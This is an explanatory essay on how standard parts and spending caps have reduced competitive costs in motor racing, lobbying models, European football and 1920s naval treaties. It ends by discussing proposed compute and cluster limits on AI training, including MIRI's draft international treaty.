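The Italian company Dallara has supplied IndyCar since the 1990s and makes the chassis that every team uses. In 2012 every car also had Dallara's bodywork, the outer panels and wings that direct the air. IndyCar then let its two engine makers, Chevrolet and Honda, sell their own bodywork from 2015. According to INDYCAR's *Chevrolet and Honda to produce aero kits for '15* (2013), this would encourage innovation and help fans tell the brands apart. Dallara still supplied the chassis and some of the bodywork, and the engine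 makers' sets of bodywork, known as aero kits, had to fit that chassis. IndyCar had therefore replaced part of a standard car with something close to an interface standard.

IndyCar's chief executive, Mark Miles, said that each manufacturer was spending an eight-figure sum a year on the competition, according to *Significant cost savings expected from IndyCar's aero freeze* (Alley, 2017), an article in the motorsport magazine RACER. The money went to staff, wind tunnels, computer simulations and track tests. The article concluded that the experiment had done little to improve the racing. SportsBusiness Journal (2017) called the kits "exorbitant, brittle and overly complex".

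Teams also paid more. *Order up* (INDYCAR, 2014) gave the price of a package as $75,000. *IndyCar's 2018 bodywork pricing set* (alley, 2017) reports that by 2017 teams had paid an estimated $125,000 to $165,000 for a kit, plus about $15,000 a year for updates until IndyCar banned them. The figures may not cover exactly the same parts, so they don't prove that the price doubled, but competition between two suppliers clearly hadn't made the bodywork cheap.

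The expense also discouraged newcomers. Alley (2016) reported in *INDYCAR* that other carmakers were interested in supplying engines, but had little experience with racing aerodynamics and didn't see how it would help them sell cars. Jay Frye, IndyCar's president of competition, confirmed in *New Aero Kit Part of Bigger INDYCAR Plan* (Inside INdiana Business) that other manufacturers had not wanted to join the aero kit programme.

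IndyCar therefore banned further development of the rival kits for 2017, as it announced in *Aero kit development frozen for 2017; Series plans universal car in 2018* (2016). For 2018, it replaced them with one universal kit. It chose Dallara, then in its twentieth year in the series (INDYCAR, 2017), to make the new kit.

The universal kit cost $90,000, and the price was guaranteed not to rise before the end of 2020. This was $35,000 to $75,000 less than the estimates for the old kits, but 50% more than IndyCar's original target of $60,000. Part of the reduction came from reusing pieces of the existing bodywork, such as the nose. IndyCar also stopped the yearly updates for the three years it planned to use the kit.

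Each full-season entry received two kits free, which INDYCAR (2017) counted as a saving of $180,000. Chevrolet, Honda and a grant from an Indiana state agency helped pay for the kits, so although the teams saved money, much of that saving was only a transfer for the sport as a whole. RACER estimated that a team would still have to spend $37,712 to convert each car, mostly on new electronics and engine equipment, or $75,424 for the two cars that received free kits.

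The manufacturers' development budgets mattered much more than the price of the kits. Even if every kit were $75,000 cheaper, twenty entries buying two kits each would save a total of $3 million, and only once. Chevrolet and Honda would together save $20 million every year if each stopped spending $10 million a year on development.

Of these cases, IndyCar comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the chassis and the two engine makers stayed the same while the bodywork rules changed. In 2017, the rival kits were still in use, but the manufacturers could no longer improve them. They kept researching how their existing kits worked but reportedly spent much less than before. Much of the saving therefore seems to have come from stopping development, before the move to a single supplier. The universal kit then removed most of the remaining spending and made the parts cheaper.

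The experiment doesn't show whether the manufacturers kept the money. Miles thought some should be left over for marketing the series if the carmakers kept their overall budgets about the same. RACER pointed out that Chevrolet and Honda might spend less, or find other uses for the money in IndyCar. The change also didn't bring in the third engine maker IndyCar had hoped for, and Chevrolet and Honda were still the only two in 2025.

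### Freezing an engine, and a lead with it

IndyCar's 2017 rule was an extreme kind of restricted design, in which competitors kept their own parts but couldn't change them. Formula One similarly froze engines from 2007 to 2013 and again from 2022 to 2025, allowing changes only for limited reasons such as reliability. An engine maker under a freeze has little reason to test hundreds of new designs that it can't race, so it can save a good deal of money. The amount is uncertain because companies keep these budgets private. Even in IndyCar, Chevrolet routinely refuses to discuss its spending.

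A freeze can also preserve the advantage of whoever is ahead when it begins. Suppose the best engine produces 1,000 horsepower and the worst 960, and the weaker manufacturer could normally close half the remaining gap each year. Three years of development would shrink the gap from 40 horsepower to 5. A freeze would save both manufacturers money but keep the gap at 40.

Renault had this problem during both of Formula One's freezes. In the first, its rivals gained power through changes the rules still allowed, and the FIA let Renault improve its engine for 2009 to catch up. Renault was behind again during the second freeze, but its request for help failed, and it stopped making Formula One engines after 2025. It had other reasons to stop, including the cost of designing a new engine for 2026. The FIA now offers relief to makers of weak engines to try to keep the savings without making an early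 lead permanent.

Another difficulty with tightly restricted designs is that a manufacturer may still gain an advantage by finding a gap in the tests before its rivals do. The 2026 rules limit an engine's compression ratio, which measures how far a cylinder squeezes the mixture of fuel and air before burning it, to 16. A higher ratio can get more power out of the same fuel. Until 31 May 2026 the FIA measured the ratio only when the engine was at ambient temperature. Engines run hot in races and metal parts change size as they warm up, so an engine could pass the test cold and exceed the limit on the track. From 1 June the FIA also required a measurement at 130°C, and it banned devices meant to raise the ratio above 16 in use.

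### NASCAR's Next Gen car

NASCAR teams race stock cars, which look roughly like ordinary road cars, and they traditionally built much of each car themselves. Since the Next Gen car arrived in 2022, teams have bought each main part from a single supplier and assembled the parts. NASCAR presented the car as a way to lower teams' costs over time, since they would need fewer people to design and make parts.

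Two teams, 23XI Racing and Front Row Motorsports, described the result very differently when they sued NASCAR in October 2024, alleging that it had broken antitrust law. According to their *Complaint* (2024), the parts for one car cost about $3 million a season, and running the car cost about $18 million in all, excluding the driver's salary.

These figures come from two companies that were suing for damages, and they don't show what the same teams spent before 2022. They do suggest that cheaper parts could save only a limited amount. If parts are $3 million out of $18 million, cutting their price by a third reduces the total by less than 6%. A larger saving would have to come from employing fewer engineers and builders. In October 2022, near the end of the new car's first season, Jeff Gordon of Hendrick Motorsports said his team hadn't made a profit in years. Its losses therefore began before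 the new car arrived and continued during that first season.

The teams objected to more than the price. They alleged that NASCAR could raise their costs at will by changing the technical rules, could make them buy from suppliers it had picked, and still owned the parts after a team had paid for them. A team could not enter its car in anyone else's race. In a passage quoted in On3's *23XI, Front Row lawsuit targets NASCAR for 'Anticompetitive Next Gen Requirements'*, the teams argued that this locked them into NASCAR, because they had spent years and millions of dollars learning to prepare a car that was useless anywhere else.

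The required parts were one element of the teams' broader claim that NASCAR had a monopsony, meaning that it was the only serious buyer of the top-level stock car racing they sold. NASCAR had bought a smaller racing series in 2018 and a company with major racetracks in 2019. According to the complaint, it also barred other tracks that hosted its races from holding rival stock car events. A rival series would have struggled to find tracks and, because of the Next Gen rules, cars.

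The immediate dispute was over charters, the agreements that guarantee a team entry to every race and a share of the revenue. The teams said NASCAR sent them a final contract of more than 100 pages at about 5 p.m. on 6 September 2024 and asked them to sign it by 6 p.m., a deadline it later extended to midnight. The contract barred teams from bringing certain legal claims against NASCAR. All the teams signed except 23XI and Front Row, which refused.

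NASCAR (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that most of the claims, including the one about the Next Gen rules, came too late because the law allowed only four years to sue and it had adopted those rules in 2019. This argument didn't address whether the rules harmed competition.

A judge ordered NASCAR to let the two teams race as chartered teams during the lawsuit, but an appeals court overturned the order in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michael Jordan's Racing Team Loses NASCAR Charter in Appeal* (2025). The court found that nobody had shown how the promise not to sue would harm competition. NBC Sports' *Judges rule in favor of NASCAR in key matter with 23XI Racing* quotes the judges as saying they knew of no earlier case that supported the teams' theory. The judges didn't decide whether requiring the parts was lawful.

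The case went to trial in December 2025, and the two sides settled on the ninth day. NASCAR agreed to give every chartered team a permanent charter (Crandall, 2025, *NASCAR settles antitrust case with 23XI, Front Row teams*). 23XI and Front Row got back their combined six charters and would receive the money they would have earned as chartered teams in 2025 (Jayski, 2025, *What's in the lawsuit settlement*). The teams had sought $365 million in damages (BlackBook Motorsport, *Nascar settles year-long legal feud with 23XI Racing and Front Row Motorsports*), but the two sides kept the financial terms secret.

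Because the case settled, no jury decided whether NASCAR broke the law by requiring the Next Gen parts. The main terms made public concerned charters and money, and no end to the single suppliers was announced. Permanent charters strengthen the teams, since NASCAR can no longer threaten to let them expire, but teams still have to buy the parts NASCAR chooses.

### One fault in every car

In the Next Gen car's first season, the drivers Kurt Busch and Alex Bowman suffered concussions after the backs of their cars hit the wall. Busch never returned to full-time racing. Drivers complained that the rear of the car was too stiff and passed too much of the force of a crash on to them instead of crumpling. Every team had the same rear structure and none could redesign its own, so they all had to wait for NASCAR to change it for 2023.

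Standard parts can make faults rarer but more widespread, without raising the average number of teams affected. Suppose any new design has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If ten teams each design their own part, there is about a 40% chance that at least one team has a flawed part, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share one design, there is a 5% chance that all ten have a flawed part and a 95% chance that none do. On average, half a team is affected in both cases.

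A series can also use the money it saves by developing one design instead of ten to test that design more thoroughly, and ten teams using the same part will discover its weaknesses sooner than one team would. Once somebody finds a solution, every team can use it. A shared flaw that only makes cars slow is fair, because no team gains from it. If the flaw injures drivers or stops every car at once, fairness matters much less, and the organisers would want an alternative ready. The FIA's rules for standard parts allow a team to use another component if the usual one is critically unsafe or unreliable, but this only helps if somebody already makes one.

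### Savings and control

Standard parts save the most when competitors have been spending heavily to improve the part and the new rule stops them. IndyCar's bodywork fits this description well. Formula One's gearbox may not, because the teams' designs were already so similar. The NASCAR figures are too incomplete to show whether the Next Gen car saved money overall. In all of these cases, the price of the part itself is a poor guide to the savings.

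The FIA's standard gearbox could have made some teams faster. Its standard electronic control unit did help remove traction control, but only because the FIA had decided to ban it. Similarly, a standard AI chip would slow developers down only if somebody built a limit into it or used it to enforce one.

The cases differ most in who gained power. McLaren's electronics company and Dallara both gained steady business and were hard for a rival to displace, but their customers had some protection, such as the FIA's requirement to supply every team on identical terms and IndyCar's three-year price guarantee. In NASCAR, the teams complained mainly about the organiser, which chose the suppliers, wrote the rules, owned many of the tracks and, according to the teams, also owned the parts they had paid for. A standard gives its supplier power over the competitors, but it gives at least as much to whoever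 can choose the supplier and change the specification.

The FIA shares some of that second power with the companies it regulates. To change the specification of certain engine parts that it defines but doesn't make, it needs the consent of at least half of the engine makers if the change is made two or more years before the relevant season, and three-quarters if it is made between one and two years before. With five engine makers, three-quarters means four votes, so any two that benefit from the existing standard can block a late change.

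## When does a spending cap save money, and whom does it favour?

Standard parts leave competitors free to spend their savings elsewhere. A spending cap takes away some of that freedom, so it is usually a surer way to make a contest cheaper, but economists have found contests in which a cap makes the competitors spend more in total. A cap can also save everyone money while keeping the strongest competitor ahead, as roughly happened in European football and, for a while, among the navies of the 1920s.

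### An even contest

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100 to each of them, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Economists call this a lottery contest, because spending works like buying tickets. A company that spends x against a rival that spends y can expect

expected gain = 100 × x / (x + y) − x

If both spend 25, each wins half the time and gains 50 − 25 = 25 on average. If one company raised its spending to 30, it would win about 54.5% of the time, but its expected gain would fall to 24.5. Cutting its spending to 20 would reduce its expected gain to 24.4. So neither company has a reason to change, and together they spend 50 competing for a prize of 100.

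Now suppose an organiser caps each company's spending at 10. Each spends the full 10 and would like to spend more, since one more unit would add about 2.4 to its expected winnings. Total spending falls from 50 to 20. Each company still wins half the time, and its expected gain rises from 25 to 40.

This is the simple case for a cap, and it explains why evenly matched rivals might vote for one. It assumes that the spending produces nothing else of value, such as better products.

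### When one side is stronger

A cap can have the opposite effect if one side wants the prize more and the biggest spender always wins. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) analyses two lobbyists competing for a prize such as a government contract. Each decides how much to spend without knowing the other's choice, the politician gives the contract to whoever spends more, and the loser doesn't get its money back. Economists call this an all-pay auction.

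Say the contract is worth 10 to the stronger lobbyist and 4 to the weaker one. The weaker lobbyist will never spend more than 4, so the stronger could always win by spending a little over 4. But if the weaker lobbyist knew this, it would spend nothing, and the stronger would have wasted most of its money. Both therefore have to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium the stronger lobbyist spends a random amount between 0 and 4. The weaker one spends nothing 60% of the time and otherwise also spends a random amount between 0 and 4. On average the stronger spends 2 and the weaker 0.8, for a total of 2.8, and the weaker lobbyist wins 20% of the time.

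If v₁ is the prize's value to the stronger side and v₂ its value to the weaker side, the general formula is

expected total = v₂ × (v₁ + v₂) / (2 × v₁)

which here gives 4 × 14 / 20 = 2.8.

If each lobbyist's spending is capped at 1.8, the stronger lobbyist can no longer outspend a rival who spends the maximum. If both spend 1.8, each has an even chance of winning. The contract is worth 4 to the weaker lobbyist, so an even chance of winning it is worth 2, which is more than the 1.8 it costs. The weaker lobbyist therefore spends the maximum every time. The stronger lobbyist has to do the same, and total spending rises to 3.6.

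| Cap on each lobbyist | Expected total spending | Weaker lobbyist's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 20% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 20% |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% |

A cap saves money only if it is below 1.4. Between 1.4 and 2, it raises expected total spending. Between 2 and 4, it changes how the lobbyists bid but not their expected total spending or their odds of winning.

Even a cap that saves money may do harm, because the lobbyist who values the contract less wins it half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Suppose all the spending is wasted. Without a cap, the contract is worth 8.8 on average to its winner, or 6 after subtracting the 2.8 of spending. Under a tight cap it is worth only 7 on average to its winner, so the cap has to be below 0.5 for the two lobbyists together to be better off than without one. This matters less if the public doesn't share the lobbyists'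 valuations. Che and Gale give the example of consumers, who may lobby too little because each leaves the work to the others, so there may be good reason for a cap that helps them.

They also suggest that capping each company's research and development spending could raise total spending and shorten the expected wait for an innovation. If so, a mild cap intended to slow a technological race could speed it up by bringing a discouraged rival back in.

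### How common is the perverse result?

The perverse result requires a contest in which spending slightly more than a rival guarantees victory. Fang (2002) showed in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* that it doesn't occur in a lottery contest. With the same valuations of 10 and 4 and no cap, the two sides spend about 2.04 and 0.82, or 2.86 in all. Under a cap of 1.8, the stronger side cuts its spending to 1.8 and the weaker side raises its own to 0.88, so the total falls to 2.68.

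Most real competitions fall between a lottery and an auction. The richest football club usually beats the poorest but sometimes loses, and a company with slightly less computing power may still train the better model.

A cap's effect also depends on the number of competitors. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) shows that in contests with a great many entrants, such as college admissions, a binding cap always lowers total effort as long as each extra unit of effort costs no more than the one before. In the lobbying example, by contrast, lowering the cap from just above 2 to just below it makes the weaker lobbyist switch from usually staying out to always competing. In a large contest, no single entrant's decision has such a large effect, and everyone faces almost the same competition. If extra effort becomes steadily more expensive, a cap can raise total effort even in a large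 contest.

A cap can also attract competitors. Suppose a third lobbyist values the contract at 3.6. Without a cap, it would stay out. Under a cap of 1.1, a one-in-three chance is worth 1.2 to it, which is more than the 1.1 it would spend, so it joins, and the three together spend 3.3. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which a mild cap strengthens a lobby's bargaining position against the politician and makes it worthwhile to set up more lobbies. Evidence from US states fits this prediction.

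A regulator usually doesn't know how much each side values the prize. According to *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, a lower cap can increase total spending in a particular contest, but it always reduces expected total spending when the valuations are unknown. The risk of increasing spending is therefore a poor reason to reject caps altogether, though it is a better reason to worry about mild caps in a small field with one clear leader. Frontier AI is a small field, with only a few developers.

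Breaking ties with a coin toss is also a simplification. According to *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006), if the politician has a favourite, a cap always helps that favourite, and tightening a binding cap always lowers expected spending. When everyone has spent the maximum, something other than money has to decide the winner, which may be a designer's skill in motor racing or an old friendship in politics.

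### Caps that competitors can exceed at a price

Che and Gale assumed that nobody could break the cap. Kaplan and Wettstein pointed out in a comment, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, that people often can if they are willing to pay. Ehud Barak won Israel's 1999 election, and his party was later fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance laws, including by raising $1.2 million illegally. The University of Oregon obeyed strict limits on recruiting college athletes but spent $3 million on a locker room to impress them.

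Suppose a lobbyist in the earlier example may exceed the cap of 1.8 but must pay a fine equal to the excess. The stronger lobbyist can again outspend the weaker, so the weaker has no new reason to compete. Each lobbyist decides how much to pay in total, fines included, and faces the same choice as it did without a cap. The expected total is still 2.8, and the weaker lobbyist still wins 20% of the time, but about 0.4 of the total now goes on fines, leaving 2.4 for lobbying.

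Kaplan and Wettstein therefore found that a cap of this kind always reduces the money spent on the contest but saves the contestants nothing. The people who used to receive the money lose, and whoever collects the fines gains.

In their reply, *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (2006) accepted this for rivals with equal costs but not for rivals with unequal ones. Suppose two lobbyists both value a prize at 10, but one can raise each dollar at half the other's cost. Without a cap, their expected costs total 5. Now suppose spending is capped at 6, and each unit above the cap brings bad publicity that hurts either lobbyist by 1. The publicity hurts both equally, so the better fundraiser's proportional cost advantage shrinks. The contest becomes closer, and the expected total rises to 6. A fine would have left the total at 5, because the better fundraiser could also raise the money for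 the fine at half the cost.

They say this can also happen when a cap is high enough that only the better fundraiser reaches it. That lobbyist has to replace some of its spending with a less efficient kind of effort. The cap doesn't restrict the weaker lobbyist, which now has a better chance of winning and so competes harder.

The two pairs of economists disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A cap makes two unequal rivals compete harder if it narrows the gap between them; otherwise, it doesn't change their total costs. A rule-maker would need to know whether the richest competitor can simply pay the penalty and exceed the cap.

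### Spending on something the cap leaves out

Oregon's locker room is a substitute, something uncapped that does part of the job of the capped spending. Formula One had the same problem with engines, which its first cost cap left out. How much of the saving remains depends mainly on how good the substitute is.

In the even contest for a prize of 100, a cap of 10 reduced total spending from 50 to 20. Suppose each company can also buy an uncapped substitute that adds 60% as much strength per unit of money. Each company then spends about 8.3 on the substitute on top of the permitted 10, for a total of about 37. The cap now saves about 13 instead of 30. If the substitute were as good as the original, the cap would save nothing.

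A tighter cap also makes less effective substitutes worth buying. With a cap of 10, neither company would buy a substitute less than 40% as effective as the capped spending. With a cap of 5, there is so little capped spending in the contest that even a substitute 20% as effective breaks even. Rule-makers who halve a cap should therefore expect competitors to spend money on things that nobody had thought worth regulating.

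A poor substitute wastes money but still slows the contest, since each company in the example ends with a strength of 15, compared with 25 before the cap. A good one does neither, and competitors may discover a good one only because the cap made them look. (In AI, better algorithms are the obvious candidate to replace compute.)

### Equal and proportional caps

A cap can give every competitor the same limit, or it can give stronger competitors a higher one. This choice largely determines who benefits.

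In the uneven lottery contest with valuations of 10 and 4, the stronger side wins about 71% of the time and has an expected gain of 5.1. No equal cap can raise that gain. Even if the cap cut both sides' spending almost to nothing, the stronger side would win only half the time, and its expected gain would be about 5.

Suppose instead that each side must spend half what it spent before. The odds stay the same, and total spending falls from 2.86 to 1.43. The stronger side's expected gain rises from 5.1 to 6.1 and the weaker side's from 0.3 to 0.7. Both would support this cap, although it is much less attractive to a weaker side that expects to grow, because a limit based on past strength stops it from ever using its new strength.

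### Football clubs may spend what they earn

European football chose proportional spending limits. Clubs that finish near the top of their national league can enter the lucrative Champions League, while those near the bottom drop into a lower division and lose a great deal of money. Clubs therefore bid against each other for players, and many used to spend more than they earned and rely on an owner to cover the losses.

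UEFA, European football's governing body, agreed on rules against this in 2009 and began to apply them in the 2011–12 season. Under the break-even rule, a club had to cover its football spending with football income, such as tickets, television and sponsorship, over several seasons combined. Its owner could cover a limited loss. UEFA did not count spending on stadiums and youth teams, which it wanted to encourage.

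UEFA later added a squad-cost ratio, which it phased in over three years. A club may now spend no more than 70% of its revenue, including profits from selling players, on its squad. This spending includes the wages of the players and head coach, transfer fees and payments to agents.

Real Madrid has revenue of about $1.27 billion a year and Aston Villa about $490 million. Leaving aside player sales, the ratio lets Real Madrid spend about $886 million on its squad and Aston Villa $343 million. If Aston Villa's owners offered another $300 million of their own money for players, the club could not spend it without breaking the rule.

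Before the rules, a rich owner was almost the only quick way for a smaller club to catch up. New owners spent heavily at Chelsea from 2003 and at Manchester City from 2008. Chelsea now has revenue of about $640 million and Manchester City about $900 million, so the rules allow them to spend far more than most clubs that might want to copy them.

Clubs' combined losses shrank in the years after the break-even rule arrived. The rule probably contributed, since it applied directly to loss-making clubs, but television income was also rising quickly and would have reduced losses anyway. It is about as hard to prove that the rules entrenched the richest clubs, because Champions League income was already widening their lead. But the rules clearly made it harder for other clubs to catch up by running large losses.

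The ratio also doesn't limit total spending. If every club's revenue doubles, every club can spend twice as much on players, and the same players will probably just cost more. The ratio protects owners from losses, but it does little to stop clubs from outbidding each other as their revenue grows.

Football clubs have also found ways around spending limits. Accountants spread a transfer fee over the length of a player's contract, so a fee of €100 million counts as €20 million a year under a five-year contract and €12.5 million under an eight-year one. Chelsea began signing players on unusually long contracts, and UEFA then ruled that clubs could spread a fee over no more than five years. A company connected to a club's owner can also overpay for sponsorship, so that the owner's gift counts as income. To prevent this, UEFA counts such deals at fair market value.

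American leagues that cap pay generally set the same figure for every team, and an equal cap does more to help poor teams compete with rich ones. Some of these caps are soft. When Kaplan and Wettstein wrote in 2006, baseball and basketball teams could exceed the limit by paying a tax on the excess, and American football teams used signing bonuses to get around theirs. Rich teams accept equal caps partly because these leagues are closed, meaning that no team can drop into a lower division. The owners also share some of their revenue, so a rich owner gives up some chance of winning in return for lower wages and closer games. Players bear much of the cost through lower wages, and salary caps have caused several strikes and lockouts.

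### Battleships by ratio

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan planned larger battle fleets but had little money to pay for them. In February 1922, they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy to limit their navies and "reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

The treaty capped quantity and restricted design. A capital ship, which in practice meant a battleship or battlecruiser, could weigh no more than 35,000 tons and carry no gun larger than 16 inches in calibre. The treaty also limited the total weight of each country's aircraft carriers, and of its capital ships once it had replaced the old ones.

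| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, the five powers also agreed not to start building any new capital ships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of many they already owned or were building. They had six months to make these ships useless for war, partly by removing their guns and ammunition, and another year to finish scrapping them.

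The treaty saved money on battleships, though the amount is hard to estimate. Japan had planned four Amagi-class battlecruisers of more than 40,000 tons each and finished only one, as an aircraft carrier. The United States sank its unfinished battleship Washington as a target in 1924. The historian Roger Dingman, in an account for the U.S. Naval Institute, writes that finance ministers slashed defence budgets after the treaty, and that historians generally agree it reduced spending. Some of these ships might not have been finished even without the treaty. In the United States, Senator William Borah was already trying to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's funding, and Winston Churchill later argued that the real limit on countries' navies was their finances.

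### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty limited each smaller warship to 10,000 tons and its guns to 8 inches. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, countries could still build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they liked.

Admirals who couldn't have battleships asked for the biggest cruisers the treaty allowed. In 1925 the head of the US Navy, Edward Eberle, recommended 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, along with longer-range submarines and more aircraft carriers. Congress authorised eight cruisers but at first paid for only two. The British also built cruisers with 8-inch guns. Every navy wanted cruisers of the maximum size because smaller ones risked meeting larger ones.

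Designers also made use of how the treaty measured weight. Its "standard displacement" included crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. The American cruiser Pensacola weighed 9,100 tons by this measure and about 11,500 tons fully loaded. The exclusion let navies that needed to cross oceans carry fuel without counting it towards the limit, but it also meant that a 10,000-ton ship could be much heavier at sea.

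In 1927 the powers met at Geneva and tried to extend the limits to smaller ships, but failed. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers, the Americans and British disagreed over the size, guns and number of cruisers, and Japan wanted a better ratio than it had accepted for battleships. They reached a compromise in London in 1930. Japan could have almost 70% of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers. To make this acceptable to Japan, the United States agreed not to finish its last heavy cruiser until 1938, which would leave Japan with about 72% of the American strength in 1935.

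The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so one of 10,000 tons or less didn't count towards a country's carrier total and could have 8-inch guns like a cruiser. The London negotiators also barred these smaller carriers from having guns larger than 6.1 inches, according to the treaty text on NavWeaps (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

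The historians concluded that spending was lower over the treaty period as a whole, so the cruisers didn't use up all the money the powers had saved on battleships. The limits also changed what the navies learned to do. The Washington treaty barred the United States from strengthening its bases in much of the Pacific, so American officers had to work out how to fight across the ocean without them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, this pressure and tight budgets encouraged improvements in carriers and submarines that helped to defeat Japan in the Second World War. Carriers and submarines went on to replace the battleship, which had been the most prestigious weapon in 1922.

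### Who joins and who leaves

Whether a cap saves money for long depends on how it divides the allowance, what it leaves uncapped, and whether members can leave. These conditions can conflict.

The Washington treaty's ratios allowed the strongest powers to join. An equal cap would have required the United States and Britain to give up their lead over Japan, and neither would have agreed. Japan accepted 60% of their tonnage because it expected to do worse without a treaty. President Warren Harding had told his secretary of state that if the other powers refused a polite offer, the answer would be "God damn you, it's a race!" The United States was much richer than Japan, and Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, was still arguing in 1930 that his country couldn't win such a race.

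Many Japanese naval officers saw the ratio as dangerous and insulting. Hamaguchi got the London treaty approved, but six weeks later an attacker shot him, and he eventually died of his wounds. Opponents of the treaties gradually took control of the navy. When the powers met again in London in December 1935, Japan demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. Both refused, and the Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January 1936.

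The Washington treaty was easy to leave. It ran until the end of 1936, and any of its five members could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, which Japan did in December 1934. By then the other powers also had less reason to save it. In the 1920s, governments had thought that cutting military spending would help their economies, but in the Depression they began to see building warships as a way to create jobs. In addition, British and American leaders expected to win a new naval race.

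A sports team has far less freedom to leave than a navy does, because it needs opponents and a league, while a navy can build ships without its rivals' permission. Twelve of Europe's richest football clubs announced a breakaway Super League in April 2021, and most of them abandoned it within days after protests from fans and politicians. To keep members from undermining its limits through outsiders, the Washington treaty forbade their shipyards to build oversized warships for other countries, but it had no way to stop a member from leaving to pursue an arms race.

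## What could be capped in AI development?

A cap on AI development has to limit something measurable. The navies of the 1920s counted tons, Formula One counts dollars and processor hours, and European football compares each club's squad costs with its revenue. For AI, people have proposed limits on the size of a training run, the number of chips in one place, the share of a company's chips used for research, and how soon a new model may help build the next one. Others would limit a model's capabilities instead of these inputs.

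ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on a developer's inputs and methods from rules that only delay the release of a finished model. A release delay gives testers more time, but the company's internal models keep improving.

### The size of a training run

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty for a coalition that would be led by the United States and China. The treaty could last for decades.

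Under the draft, a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP needs no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors monitor the run. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

That ban begins at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra duties. The hypothetical model described earlier would use twelve times the compute the ban allows. Training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the treaty would forbid companies to train new models with as much compute as some that anyone can already download. People could keep using those existing models, because the treaty limits training, not inference (running a finished model). The draft also makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

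MIRI's researchers, who call their figures best guesses, chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and better algorithms will make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

A developer could easily avoid a ban on large new runs by training a powerful existing model further. The draft therefore sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, on this later training and applies it to every model that already existed when the treaty began. It is also written to prevent the sort of trick that Formula One teams played with their processors. Because chips can do more operations a second with shorter numbers, the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in standard 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so that changing the length of the numbers never lowers the count.

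Every country would face the same limits, so the country in the lead would give up the most. The Washington treaty dealt with this problem by allowing the strongest navies more tonnage, whereas MIRI's draft gives the strongest AI powers more voting power. The United States and China would at first be the only members of an executive council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the scheme. The technical body's director could change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would still give up its lead and that no government yet wants such a treaty.

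### Sixteen chips

Inspectors can monitor a training run only if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would meet the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it.

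The two limits fit together through a simple conversion. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, which makes about 1.58 × 10^16 for sixteen. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that rate:

time for 10^24 FLOP = 10^24 ÷ (0.4 × 1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 1.58 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

Few people would spend five years secretly training a model that would have been unremarkable even when they started. But the same sixteen chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP limit for further training in six months, and would pass 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring should begin, in 18 days. The cluster rule is therefore a good safeguard for the ban on large runs but a poor one for the two lower limits.

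The result also depends on which speed a regulator specifies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the H100's maximum as 133.8 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. That figure excludes the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the computation in AI training. Using it in the formula raises the result from five years to 37. A rule that specified only "peak speed" would invite the same arguments as Formula One's old limit on teraflops.

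### Why MIRI would restrict research too

Neither limit stops people from finding better ways to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for two years, a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in under seven months. After four years, the same chips would need about three weeks. Governments would have to keep reducing the permitted cluster size until they were inspecting home computers. The MIRI researchers think such inspections may be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

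Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, according to the same estimate. The draft treaty would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the AI research the treaty would ban.

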